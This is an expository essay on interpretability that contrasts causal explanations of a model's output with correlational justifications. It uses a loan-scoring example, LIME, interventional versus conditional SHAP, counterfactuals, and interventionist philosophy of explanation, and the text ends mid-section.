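# Causal explanation and correlational justification as aims of model interpretability in practice

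## What it means to explain an output and what it means to justify it

Interpretability is the field of machine learning that studies how people can understand the outputs of models. People who build, check or use a model tend to want either a causal explanation or a justification when they ask about an output. A causal explanation is an account of what made the model give this output, such that changing the stated cause would change the output. A justification is a set of reasons to accept the output, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. The justification is correlational if the reasons are associations, such as the outcomes of similar past cases or a record of accurate predictions. People usually ask for either one in the same words ("why this output?"), and a reply to one request can look much like a reply to the other.

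Suppose a bank uses a model trained on the records of its past borrowers to score loan applications, and lends to anyone who scores at least 600. It refuses an applicant who scores 560. An analyst at the bank could explain the refusal by its cause, a missed-payment flag in the applicant's file that lowers the score by 70 points. When the analyst reruns the model with only that flag switched off, the score rises to 630, which is high enough for approval.

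The analyst could also point out that, of the 50 past borrowers most similar to the applicant in income, debts and years in work, 17 defaulted. Or the analyst could cite the model's performance on records that its developers held out of training. Given one applicant who defaulted and one who repaid, the model scored the defaulter lower 85% of the time.

Any of these answers can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a programmer typed the flag's weight as 70 instead of 7, in a model that otherwise ranks people no better than chance. The flag still caused the refusal, even if only 2 of the 50 similar borrowers defaulted. Now suppose the flag has no weight, and the same useless model took the points off for the applicant's postcode. The 17 defaults among similar borrowers are still a reason to worry about the loan. Finally, a model can rank thousands of people well and still get this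 applicant wrong, in a case where the flag had no effect and 48 of the 50 similar borrowers paid on time.

The answers also need different checks. Rerunning the model settles whether the flag made the difference. The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Seventeen of 50 is 34%, but with so few borrowers the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, and a different definition of similarity would select a different 50. The ranking figure holds for the held-out group as a whole, but the model could still rank a subgroup badly.

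### From expert systems to machine learning

Computer scientists encountered this distinction with expert systems, programs that apply rules and methods from human specialists. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) worked on a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. The original program could translate its code into English. For calcium, it printed that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's serum calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. This correctly described what the program did, but a physician could read it and still not know why calcium should matter.

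In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and others asked why its advice was sensible. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Nothing in the code contained that answer, because the program could run without the medical knowledge the programmer had needed to write it. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can bake a cake by following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

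Swartout's remedy was a second program that wrote the adviser and recorded how it did so. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and drew on two bodies of knowledge. The first was a causal model, in which low potassium, high calcium and digitalis itself all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia. The second was a set of general principles of practice, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. When the new adviser prompted for a potassium level, the physician could type "why?" and read how low potassium can lead to the arrhythmia and why the dose would therefore be lowered.

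Justification in Swartout's sense was therefore causal in two ways, because the reasons were causal facts about the heart and because those facts had been used to write the code. Later uses of the word do not require either.

Biran and McKeown (2017) point out in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* that learned models are harder to explain to users than expert systems were. A user could often read the rules behind an expert system's conclusion and decide whether to agree. A complete account of a learned model's arithmetic is little help to anyone without training in machine learning, even an expert in medicine or lending. Their system instead writes a short text about the evidence. It compares each input's effect in this case (its weight times its value) with its typical effect for the predicted class (its weight times the class average). If a missed-payment flag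 usually counts heavily towards refusal and does so here, it is normal evidence. If low income usually counts heavily towards refusal but hardly counts here, the text reports missing evidence, which the reader may take as a warning. In their experiment, the texts helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. These justifications use the model's real weights, so they stay tied to the process that produced the output, but they no longer depend on any causal theory of the domain.

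*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, takes two definitions from *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017). Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification explains why a decision is good, but need not describe how the decision was made.

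Miller also reports that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation of an event unless it comes with a causal account of the generalisation, so "17 out of 50" may leave the applicant still asking why. A second finding is that people who ask why something happened usually mean "why this rather than that?". The applicant may want to know why the bank refused rather than approved, or why it refused this application and accepted a colleague's on the same salary. If the colleague's file matches in everything but the missed payment, the flag is enough to answer both questions, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused outright rather than offering a smaller sum.

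Writers still disagree about whether a justification must include the explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on reason-giving in law, holds that it must. It defines an explanation as the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as those factors plus an account of why the decision is right and just. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, separate the two more sharply. For them, an explanation describes what happened in the process, and a justification gives reasons that the person affected can find reasonable. Those reasons may include a norm that nobody had in mind when designing the system. On this view, the bank could justify its refusal by citing a policy of protecting people from debts they cannot repay, even if the model's builders never considered that policy.

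Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when its real motive is to keep poorer applicants out. Under the broader definition of justification, a reason counts whether or not it led to the decision, so we can say that the company has offered a justification and then ask whether it is a good one. Philosophers make a related distinction between motivating and normative reasons.

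### Belief, fairness and conviction

Reasons to accept a refusal can be reasons to believe a prediction or reasons to approve of a decision. Epistemic justification means good grounds for believing that an output is correct; normative justification means good grounds for holding a decision right or fair. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which calls the second kind moral justification, suggests that it may presuppose the first, since a model that gives unreliable outputs will almost inevitably treat people unfairly. The dependence does not run the other way. Seventeen defaults among 50 similar borrowers support the belief that this applicant is a risk. They do not settle whether a bank should hold a payment missed during an illness against someone, or how much risk is too much. (Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, grounds even the epistemic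 kind in the reliability of the process.)

French university admissions show that knowing what caused a decision can leave open whether it was justified. Tajouri and colleagues recount that, under the system France used until 2018, universities often drew lots between equally good candidates for oversubscribed subjects. The cause of those decisions was clear, yet the country's highest administrative court pointed out in December 2017 that the practice had no legal basis. The algorithm that replaced it has a legal basis, and officials can describe how it works. Most rejected applicants do not dispute its legality but object that a good student deserves the course of their choice. Neither the description nor the law answers that objection.

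An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced its output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that people's explanations of their own choices can also be plausible without being faithful. When experimenters secretly switched the outcomes of participants' choices, some gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made.

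The risk is greatest with post hoc explanations, which a separate method such as LIME or SHAP produces after the fact without changing the model. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports an example that the philosopher Boris Babic gave at a 2022 panel. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says this was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Such an explanation can fit the data even if it has nothing to do with the judge's thinking. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* grants that explanations of neural networks are often easy to follow without being faithful to the computation, and argues that the field is broadly right to accept this.

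Plausibility should not count as justification either. "Your income is unstable" might satisfy our applicant, but if the income is steady and the model does not use it, the sentence gives neither the cause of the refusal nor a good reason for it. Miller notes that when an explanation is meant to win trust, a convincing but less likely account may serve the explainer better than the true cause.

### Observing, intervening, and the model as against the world

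"Changing the cause would change the output" is a claim about an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value, written do(X = x), while observing it means finding that it has that value. Intervening and observing can give very different numbers. Let F be the missed-payment flag and R the bank's refusal. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have the flag, and the bank refuses 160 of them. It also refuses 80 of the 800 applicants without the flag.

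Suppose an auditor picks out the 240 refused applicants and looks in their files. The flag appears in 160 of them:

P(F = 1 | R = 1) = 160/240 ≈ 0.67,

against 0.20 among all applicants. Now suppose instead that a manager orders staff to refuse everybody. The share with the flag stays where it was:

P(F = 1 | do(R = 1)) = 0.20,

because a refusal does not put a missed payment in anyone's file. Seeing a refusal is evidence of the flag. Making a refusal has no effect on it.

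In the other direction, the numbers agree if flagged and unflagged applicants differ in no other way. Switching the flag on in every file would then lead the bank to refuse 80% of applicants, the same rate as among those who already had the flag. But if flagged applicants also tend to have low incomes, and the model counts income, then income accounts for some of the 160 refusals, and switching the flag on for everyone would produce a rate below 80%.

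A structural causal model makes such assumptions explicit through a set of variables and an equation for each that describes how its causes produce it. Here F is set from outside the model, and the equation for R uses F and the rest of the file. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Miller summarises how the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl use these models to define the cause of a particular event. The cause and the event must both have occurred, the event would not have occurred if the cause had taken some other value, and the stated cause must contain nothing superfluous. For our applicant, the flag meets all three conditions, but "the flag and the postcode" fails the third if the flag was enough by itself.

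With a scoring model, the analyst can run the test directly by changing one entry in a file and scoring it again. Finding out what causes borrowers to default is harder. Suppose that 30% of past borrowers with a missed payment defaulted, against 5% of the rest. Deleting the missed-payment flag from every file would raise many scores by 70 points but would not make anyone more likely to repay. The two default rates are consistent with late fees pushing people towards default, and also with a shortage of money causing both the missed payment and the default. Paying the missed bill on the borrower's behalf might help in the first case but would do nothing in the second.

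The cause of the model's output is separate from the cause of the event it predicts. "The flag lowered the score" can be a correct causal explanation of the refusal even if missed payments accompany defaults without causing them. Reasons for believing something can likewise differ from the reasons it is so. *A Logic of Knowing Why* (2016) gives the example of a flagpole's shadow, whose length can justify a belief about the pole's height but does not explain why the pole is that tall.

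*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, proposes judging explanations on both counts. An explanation has "model-fit" if it makes the system's procedure intelligible and checkable, and "world-fit" if it ties the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess in the domain. An explanation that cites a missed payment scores well on both. One that cites a flag that worked only because of a typing error would have model-fit but little world-fit.

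### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

A practitioner is someone who builds, validates, audits or relies on a model at work. At the bank, the data scientist who built the scoring model has to decide what to change when it goes wrong. A model validator, who works separately from the builders, decides whether the bank may use the model, and so must consider thousands of future applicants. The loan officer has to answer one applicant and may be able to overrule the score. An outside auditor checks the bank's conduct against a rule. Outside the bank, a clinician must act on a prediction about one patient, often without access to the model's workings, and an interpretability researcher may want to know what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

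*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) organises the subject around the different answers that different groups want. Even one person may want a mixture. Tajouri and colleagues give an invented reply to a developer about a refused loan. It lists how far each input pushed the score, reports that the model ranks applicants well overall, and warns that it makes too many errors on applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. Only the first part concerns the cause of this refusal. They tell an auditor, more briefly, that the score fell below the minimum set by regulatory guidelines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute article holds that doctors and patients often want to know that someone has tested the model properly and that it behaves reliably, and may get little from its mathematics.

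According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, practitioners (developers and decision-making authorities) also have the burden of showing that a model is reliable. The applicant has to live with the decision and may want to challenge it. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that the explanations people in this position now receive mostly describe the system, and that practitioners should give them justifications as well.

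## What the common tools report

An analyst who suspects that the missed-payment flag affected an output can switch it off and rerun the model. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations to try by hand, so practitioners use tools that run the model many times and summarise the results. LIME and SHAP, two feature attribution methods, score each input's contribution to an output. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have altered the output. Other tools find similar or typical past cases.

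### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. To explain how a classifier labelled a piece of text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then picks a small number of words and fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs f, choosing the coefficients that minimise

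Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z is a copy and π(z) is its weight. The coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

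LIME deletes the words itself, so each copy is an intervention on the classifier's input. A large coefficient is therefore evidence that the word affects the output for texts close to this one. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe LIME's output as a potential statistical association. They point out that if LIME highlights age in a loan decision, we still don't know whether age affects creditworthiness or stands in for something else. They are right that LIME leaves this question about borrowers open, but it does provide causal evidence about the model.

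The evidence from a local linear explanation is only as good as the linear approximation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) adapts an example about insects from Miller. Someone told that a creature has six legs and four wings concludes that it is a bee. Three wings would not change their mind, since a bee can lose a wing, but two might make them think it is a fly. They would only call it a spider if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can describe these judgements. The user also has to choose how large an area around the case the explanation should cover. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces a figure in which straight lines fitted to the same curve around the same point differ greatly depending on the range they cover. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if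 the model is highly non-linear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and telling the user.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here the participants are the inputs, and they divide the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the expected output moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. The score of input i is

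φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when the inputs in S have this case's values and the others are unknown. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores and a baseline add up to the model's output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's scores are also additive, and they show that its regression returns Shapley values if it weights the perturbed copies in a particular way. With its usual weights, LIME does not return Shapley values, and its scores can break the first or third property.

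An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so software often uses a random sample of them. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that two approximate SHAP runs on the same case can identify different inputs as important only because their random seeds differ.

The proof also does not specify how to calculate v(S). Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the calculation has to fill in values for them. The interventional version uses values drawn from the data as a whole, whatever the known inputs are. The conditional version (also called observational) uses values from cases that match the known inputs.

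Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the output f = x₁. The model never uses x₂, but in the data x₂ always equals x₁. Each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The output for the case (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

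| Known inputs | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders, and each counts for half. The interventional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0,

and the conditional scores are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25
φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

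The versions differ only when x₂ is the only known input. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we know that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1, x₁ doesn't change, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores.

Suppose x₁ is the missed-payment flag and x₂ records a warning letter that the bank files after every missed payment. The conditional scores for the letter and the flag would be equal, although deleting the letter from the file would not change the model's score.

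### The dispute over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they proposed approximating it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is actually the right quantity, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately are making it worse. They distinguish an applicant's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. The numbers cause the output regardless of how borrowers' real attributes affect one another, and the interventional version needs no other causal knowledge.

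Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are more cautious. They write that most attribution methods compute associations, which are causal only under rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose. The two papers can be reconciled by distinguishing a change to a borrower's file from a change to the borrower. We can change the income entry in a file without assuming anything about borrowers. But changing a borrower's actual income may also change their debts and savings, so predicting the effect requires a causal model of the borrower's finances.

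A more serious objection is that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. In the small example it has to evaluate (0, 1), which does no harm because the model ignores x₂. A real credit model might have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, compare this to asking a five-year-old who has never been to school about algebraic topology. Models that fit the same data equally well can give different predictions for such inputs. Freiesleben and König accept this kind of probing for debugging and robustness checks, but think that for most purposes people want to know how the model behaves on inputs like those in its training data.

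Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of score depends on the use. They trained a model to predict default from records of a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of score. Starting with the highest-ranked, they set up to ten inputs to their average values, one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This result follows almost directly from how the score is defined. In a linear model, an input's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's output falls when that input is set to its average.

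Their second experiment favours the conditional version. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response from the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the true 40, because these scores also assign importance to genes the model dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want to see those genes too, since several models might fit the data equally well.

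Chen and colleagues also predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but the conditional version still gave it credit. They think this could help detect bias, because an auditor could check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute that its builders left out. But body mass index cannot be part of a causal explanation of the output, since changing it would not change the model's prediction. A conditional score measures an association in the data, so a practitioner who wants to know what caused the model's output needs the interventional score.

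### Important inputs that predict nothing

An input can also affect a model's output without predicting the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model in which age scores as important even though it does not predict default, because the model uses age to correct other inputs that do.

To put numbers on this, suppose that a typical borrower's credit history is as long as their age minus 20, and that people with a longer history than is usual for their age are more likely to repay. A good model would then calculate

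surplus = years of history − (age − 20).

An applicant aged 50 with 25 years of history has a surplus of −5, while an applicant aged 40 with the same history has a surplus of +5. Changing the age in the file changes the output, so it is correct to score age as a cause of the output. But if surpluses are distributed the same way at every age, older and younger borrowers default equally often, and the bank can't predict risk from age alone. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. The attribution is faithful to the model here, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fact about older borrowers.

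Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that the same thing happens with conditional Shapley values calculated directly from data. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading follows

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and U is random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. Suppose the reading is 125. If the patient skipped breakfast, the expected reading is 85 without diabetes and 125 with it, so diabetes is very likely. If C was 100, the expected reading is already 125 without diabetes, so breakfast accounts for it. Large breakfasts therefore get negative scores, and a careless reader might conclude that they protect against diabetes.

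Martin and Haufe propose to calculate an input's contribution while intervening on the other inputs instead of observing them:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

If someone sets the glucose reading to 125, it no longer carries information about the patient, and breakfast scores zero. Scoring each input by itself would also give breakfast zero, but it would miss inputs that only work together, such as two switches that turn on a light when exactly one is up. The proposal requires a causal diagram of the domain, with no hidden common causes. It also answers a question about diabetes, while a data scientist debugging the loan model would still want to know that the model uses age.

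### Counterfactual explanations

For our applicant, one counterfactual explanation is "if your file had shown no missed payment, the bank would have approved the loan". Software finds counterfactuals by searching for inputs close to the applicant's that get the desired result, and rerunning the model confirms them. Of the common tools, counterfactuals give the most direct causal explanation of a single output, because they report an intervention and its effect without averaging or approximation. They can also be short. Martens and colleagues contrast a SHAP list of 100 inputs with a counterfactual stating only that $200 more in income would have been enough.

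Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that one can always provide arbitrarily many counterfactuals for the same decision. Our applicant needs 40 more points. Removing the flag would add 70, but a higher income or a smaller loan might also be enough. Somebody has to choose which change to report, and Martens and colleagues show how the choice can mislead. They imagine a bank that has two true statements about its model. It tells an applicant that she needs a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but deliberately withholds the fact that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

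Freiesleben and König argue that the choice of counterfactuals should depend on their purpose. A counterfactual about age is useless to someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time, because nobody can become younger, but someone who suspects age discrimination needs it. They add that counterfactuals offer very limited insight into the model as a whole.

The model may approve the applicant if her income entry is $200 higher. But if she has to change jobs to earn the extra money, her years with her current employer reset to zero, and the new application may fail. Some researchers therefore build counterfactuals from a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which again requires knowledge about the world.

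### Nearest cases and prototypes

The 50 borrowers in the analyst's answer were similar in income, debts and years in work. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe another way to find similar cases, which uses the trained model to measure the distance between cases. The tool finds the training cases that the model treats as most like the new one, and the analyst can show them to the person affected.

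The outcomes of the cases on either list can serve as correlational justification, but the two lists are evidence for different things. If a mistyped weight makes the missed-payment flag dominate the model, the applicant's nearest cases by the model's measure will mostly be other people with the flag, rich or poor. That list helps a data scientist spot the error, but it is weaker evidence about whether this applicant will repay than a comparison with borrowers in a similar financial position.

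In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez groups similar cases with two other kinds of example, prototypes and influential instances. Prototypes are typical members of a class. Influential instances are the training examples that most shaped an output, so naming them is a causal claim about the model's training. Páez notes that all these methods need data that people can understand by looking at it. People can learn something from a photograph of a typical husky, but not from a row of 300 unlabelled numbers.

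Some models compute their output by comparing the input with learned cases. Watson gives the example of ProtoPNet, an image classifier that identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by comparing parts of the picture with prototypes it learned in training. Showing the user those prototypes explains what produced the output, which a list of similar cases looked up afterwards may not do.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

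An explanation of what a network has learned should change when its trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues applied this test in 2018 to saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods still produced much the same maps, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. Others, including the simplest gradient-based method, produced different maps.

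*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises this result as showing that post hoc tools gave reassuring explanations even for completely untrained models. That is true of the methods that failed. The experiment did not cover LIME or SHAP scores for loan files, and passing it is weak evidence that a method works, because a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong things.

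Researchers have also checked whether different tools agree. Sarpong and Commey report the findings of Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, a disagreement that a practitioner who runs only one tool would not see. A correlation of 1 means that the tools rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

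Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. In the worked example, the scores (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) are correct calculations of different quantities. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method builds in its own choices, such as what to use in place of a missing input. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices along with the scores. A checklist would not remove disagreement caused by ordinary errors, such as random sampling error or a badly fitting linear model.

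Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some disagreement is unavoidable. As Sarpong and Commey describe the result, no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites another finding from the same work, that many popular methods do no better than random attribution, while methods designed for a specific task can be reliable.

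Tests of faithfulness are easy to misread. Afroogh and colleagues discuss a study of a language model that assigned protocols for brain scans. The attribution method Integrated Gradients highlighted certain words in the requests, and removing those words made the model's performance much worse, which suggests that the model depended on them. Experts then found that the highlighted words were often generic and missed the clinically decisive concepts. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the attribution maps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. But the experts' verdict shows that the explanation was implausible to a clinician, as one would expect if it faithfully described a model that relies on poor evidence.

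Explanations can also be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which adversaries produced almost any attribution map they liked while hardly changing the prediction. Freiesleben and König deny that this makes the tools wrong. They argue that each tool describes only one aspect of a model, so someone can hide bad behaviour from SHAP or from LIME but not from every technique all the time. They conclude that practitioners need several kinds of evidence. A data scientist with full access to the model can gather that evidence, but this is harder for an outside auditor who receives only the explanations a bank has chosen to send.

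### Are post hoc explanations rationalisations?

Hatherley and colleagues describe the criticism that post hoc explanations are rationalisations. Critics such as Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold" because they approximate a model's reasoning without reproducing it, and so give users a false sense of understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be equal to the model, making the model unnecessary.

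Rudin's argument applies to a simplified copy of a whole model, but not to a counterfactual, which makes a true statement about one case without copying the model. An exact interventional SHAP score is likewise a correct answer to a narrow question. These explanations are incomplete, and misleading when presented as the full story. The critics are right that none of them shows the steps between input and output. Finding those steps takes methods such as activation patching, which changes a network's internal activity.

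Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanation mainly by pointing to what users can do with it. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with maps of the important regions than with the system alone, and they were better at following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found the opposite, including one in which explanations made human–AI teams perform worse.

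The radiology result is good evidence that the maps were useful but weak evidence that they were faithful, because a map that draws attention to a suspicious patch of lung could help a radiologist even if the model had responded to something else. An experiment by Wang and Yin, which Hatherley and colleagues also cite, bears more directly on causes. In it, explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Anyone who can predict this has some causal knowledge of the model, regardless of how they acquired it.

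Hatherley and colleagues also compare the tools to human experts, whom we trust even though their accounts of their own judgements often do not match how they reached them. Oh makes the same comparison. Freiesleben and König had already rejected it. They accept that people often give justifications in place of their actual reasons, but see no argument there for accepting the same from software. The comparison supports relying on an expert or a model with a good record, but it does not support the explanation either one gives, because the trust is based on the record.

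A better defence treats post hoc explanations as scientific models. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to Newtonian physics, which is accurate enough for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use it safely. On this view, a LIME explanation needs a statement of the range over which it holds, and they complain that researchers generally avoid testing for it. Páez is willing to drop the word "explanation", arguing that a simplified model only has to be "true enough" of the original and that people show they understand a system by using it successfully.

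Oh develops the idea for scientific research as "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the researcher states openly. If an attribution method highlights a protein in a model of a disease, the highlight is a hypothesis about biology that an experiment can test. The justification comes from the experiment, so the method can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Oh defends only methods that are more faithful than random attribution. Given what Bilodeau and colleagues found about popular methods, a practitioner cannot assume that a widely used tool meets this standard, and would have to test it on the task at hand.

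## The view that interpretability should find the causes

Many interpretability researchers want an account of the steps between a model's input and its output, which the common tools leave out. They think this account should identify causes, arguing that people can use causes in ways that they can't use associations.

One of those things is repair. A data scientist who knows that a mistyped weight produced the refusal knows what to fix, but could not learn this from a list of similar borrowers who defaulted. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that a key virtue of explanations that identify the parts behind a behaviour is that "they clarify how it might be changed or controlled".

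Knowing the causes also helps predict what a model will do when conditions change. Suppose a bank's lending model has learned to rely on the warning letters that follow missed payments. The bank then switches to text messages and stops filing letters. The model starts approving people it would have refused a month earlier, a failure that could not be predicted from its record on old data. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that high accuracy often depends on shortcuts that work only in the training environment, while the causes of an outcome "remain predictive under interventions".

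Finally, an auditor may need to know whether a stated reason was the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations that are more than "confabulatory just-so stories". They compare a model that predicts without explaining to an oracle, which we can believe only for outside reasons, such as its track record. They think researchers should instead base their belief on the content of the explanation.

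### Explanation by intervention

Much of this work relies on interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. On this account, one thing causally explains another if intervening on the first would change the second. Woodward (1997) writes that an explanation answers "what if things had been different" questions. It shows which of the possible outcomes would have happened under which conditions.

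Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on water X₁ and fertiliser X₂:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U stands for everything unknown. If a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre, then an extra litre of water would have made the plant about 2 centimetres taller. The formula is nothing like a law of nature, and it may fail for large changes. It still explains the plant's height if it correctly predicts the effect of some changes in water and fertiliser.

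The range of changes over which a formula holds is important in this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with Hooke's law, F = −kX, which gives the force of a spring stretched by a distance X. A spring stretched too far breaks, and the law no longer describes it. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a much wider range. A deeper explanation answers more what-if questions about the same event, which is different from covering more events. Joining Boyle's law about gases to Galileo's law about falling bodies would produce a statement that applies to more things but adds nothing to our understanding of what the pressure of a gas depends on.

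By this standard, "the flag lowers the score by 70 points" explains a little about our applicant's refusal, and a full account of how the score depends on every input explains more. The fact that 17 of 50 similar borrowers defaulted doesn't explain the score at all, because it doesn't show how the score would have changed if the inputs had been different.

Critics object that interventionism always favours the most detailed account, since more detail answers more questions. For a neural network, that would mean preferring a list of every weight to any summary. One reply, drawn from the encyclopedia's discussion of smoking, is that a less detailed cause is often more useful to name, because smoking makes a difference to most cases of lung cancer, while any single carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some of them.

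Another worry is that some explanations are mathematical, not causal. Twenty-three strawberries can't be shared equally among three children because 3 does not divide 23, and no intervention will change that. A neural network is a mathematical function, so perhaps its outputs follow from its inputs in the same way. But the network's internal values are also numbers in a computer's memory, so someone can intervene by overwriting one of them, letting the program continue and observing the output.

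### A neural network as a structural causal model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model with three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

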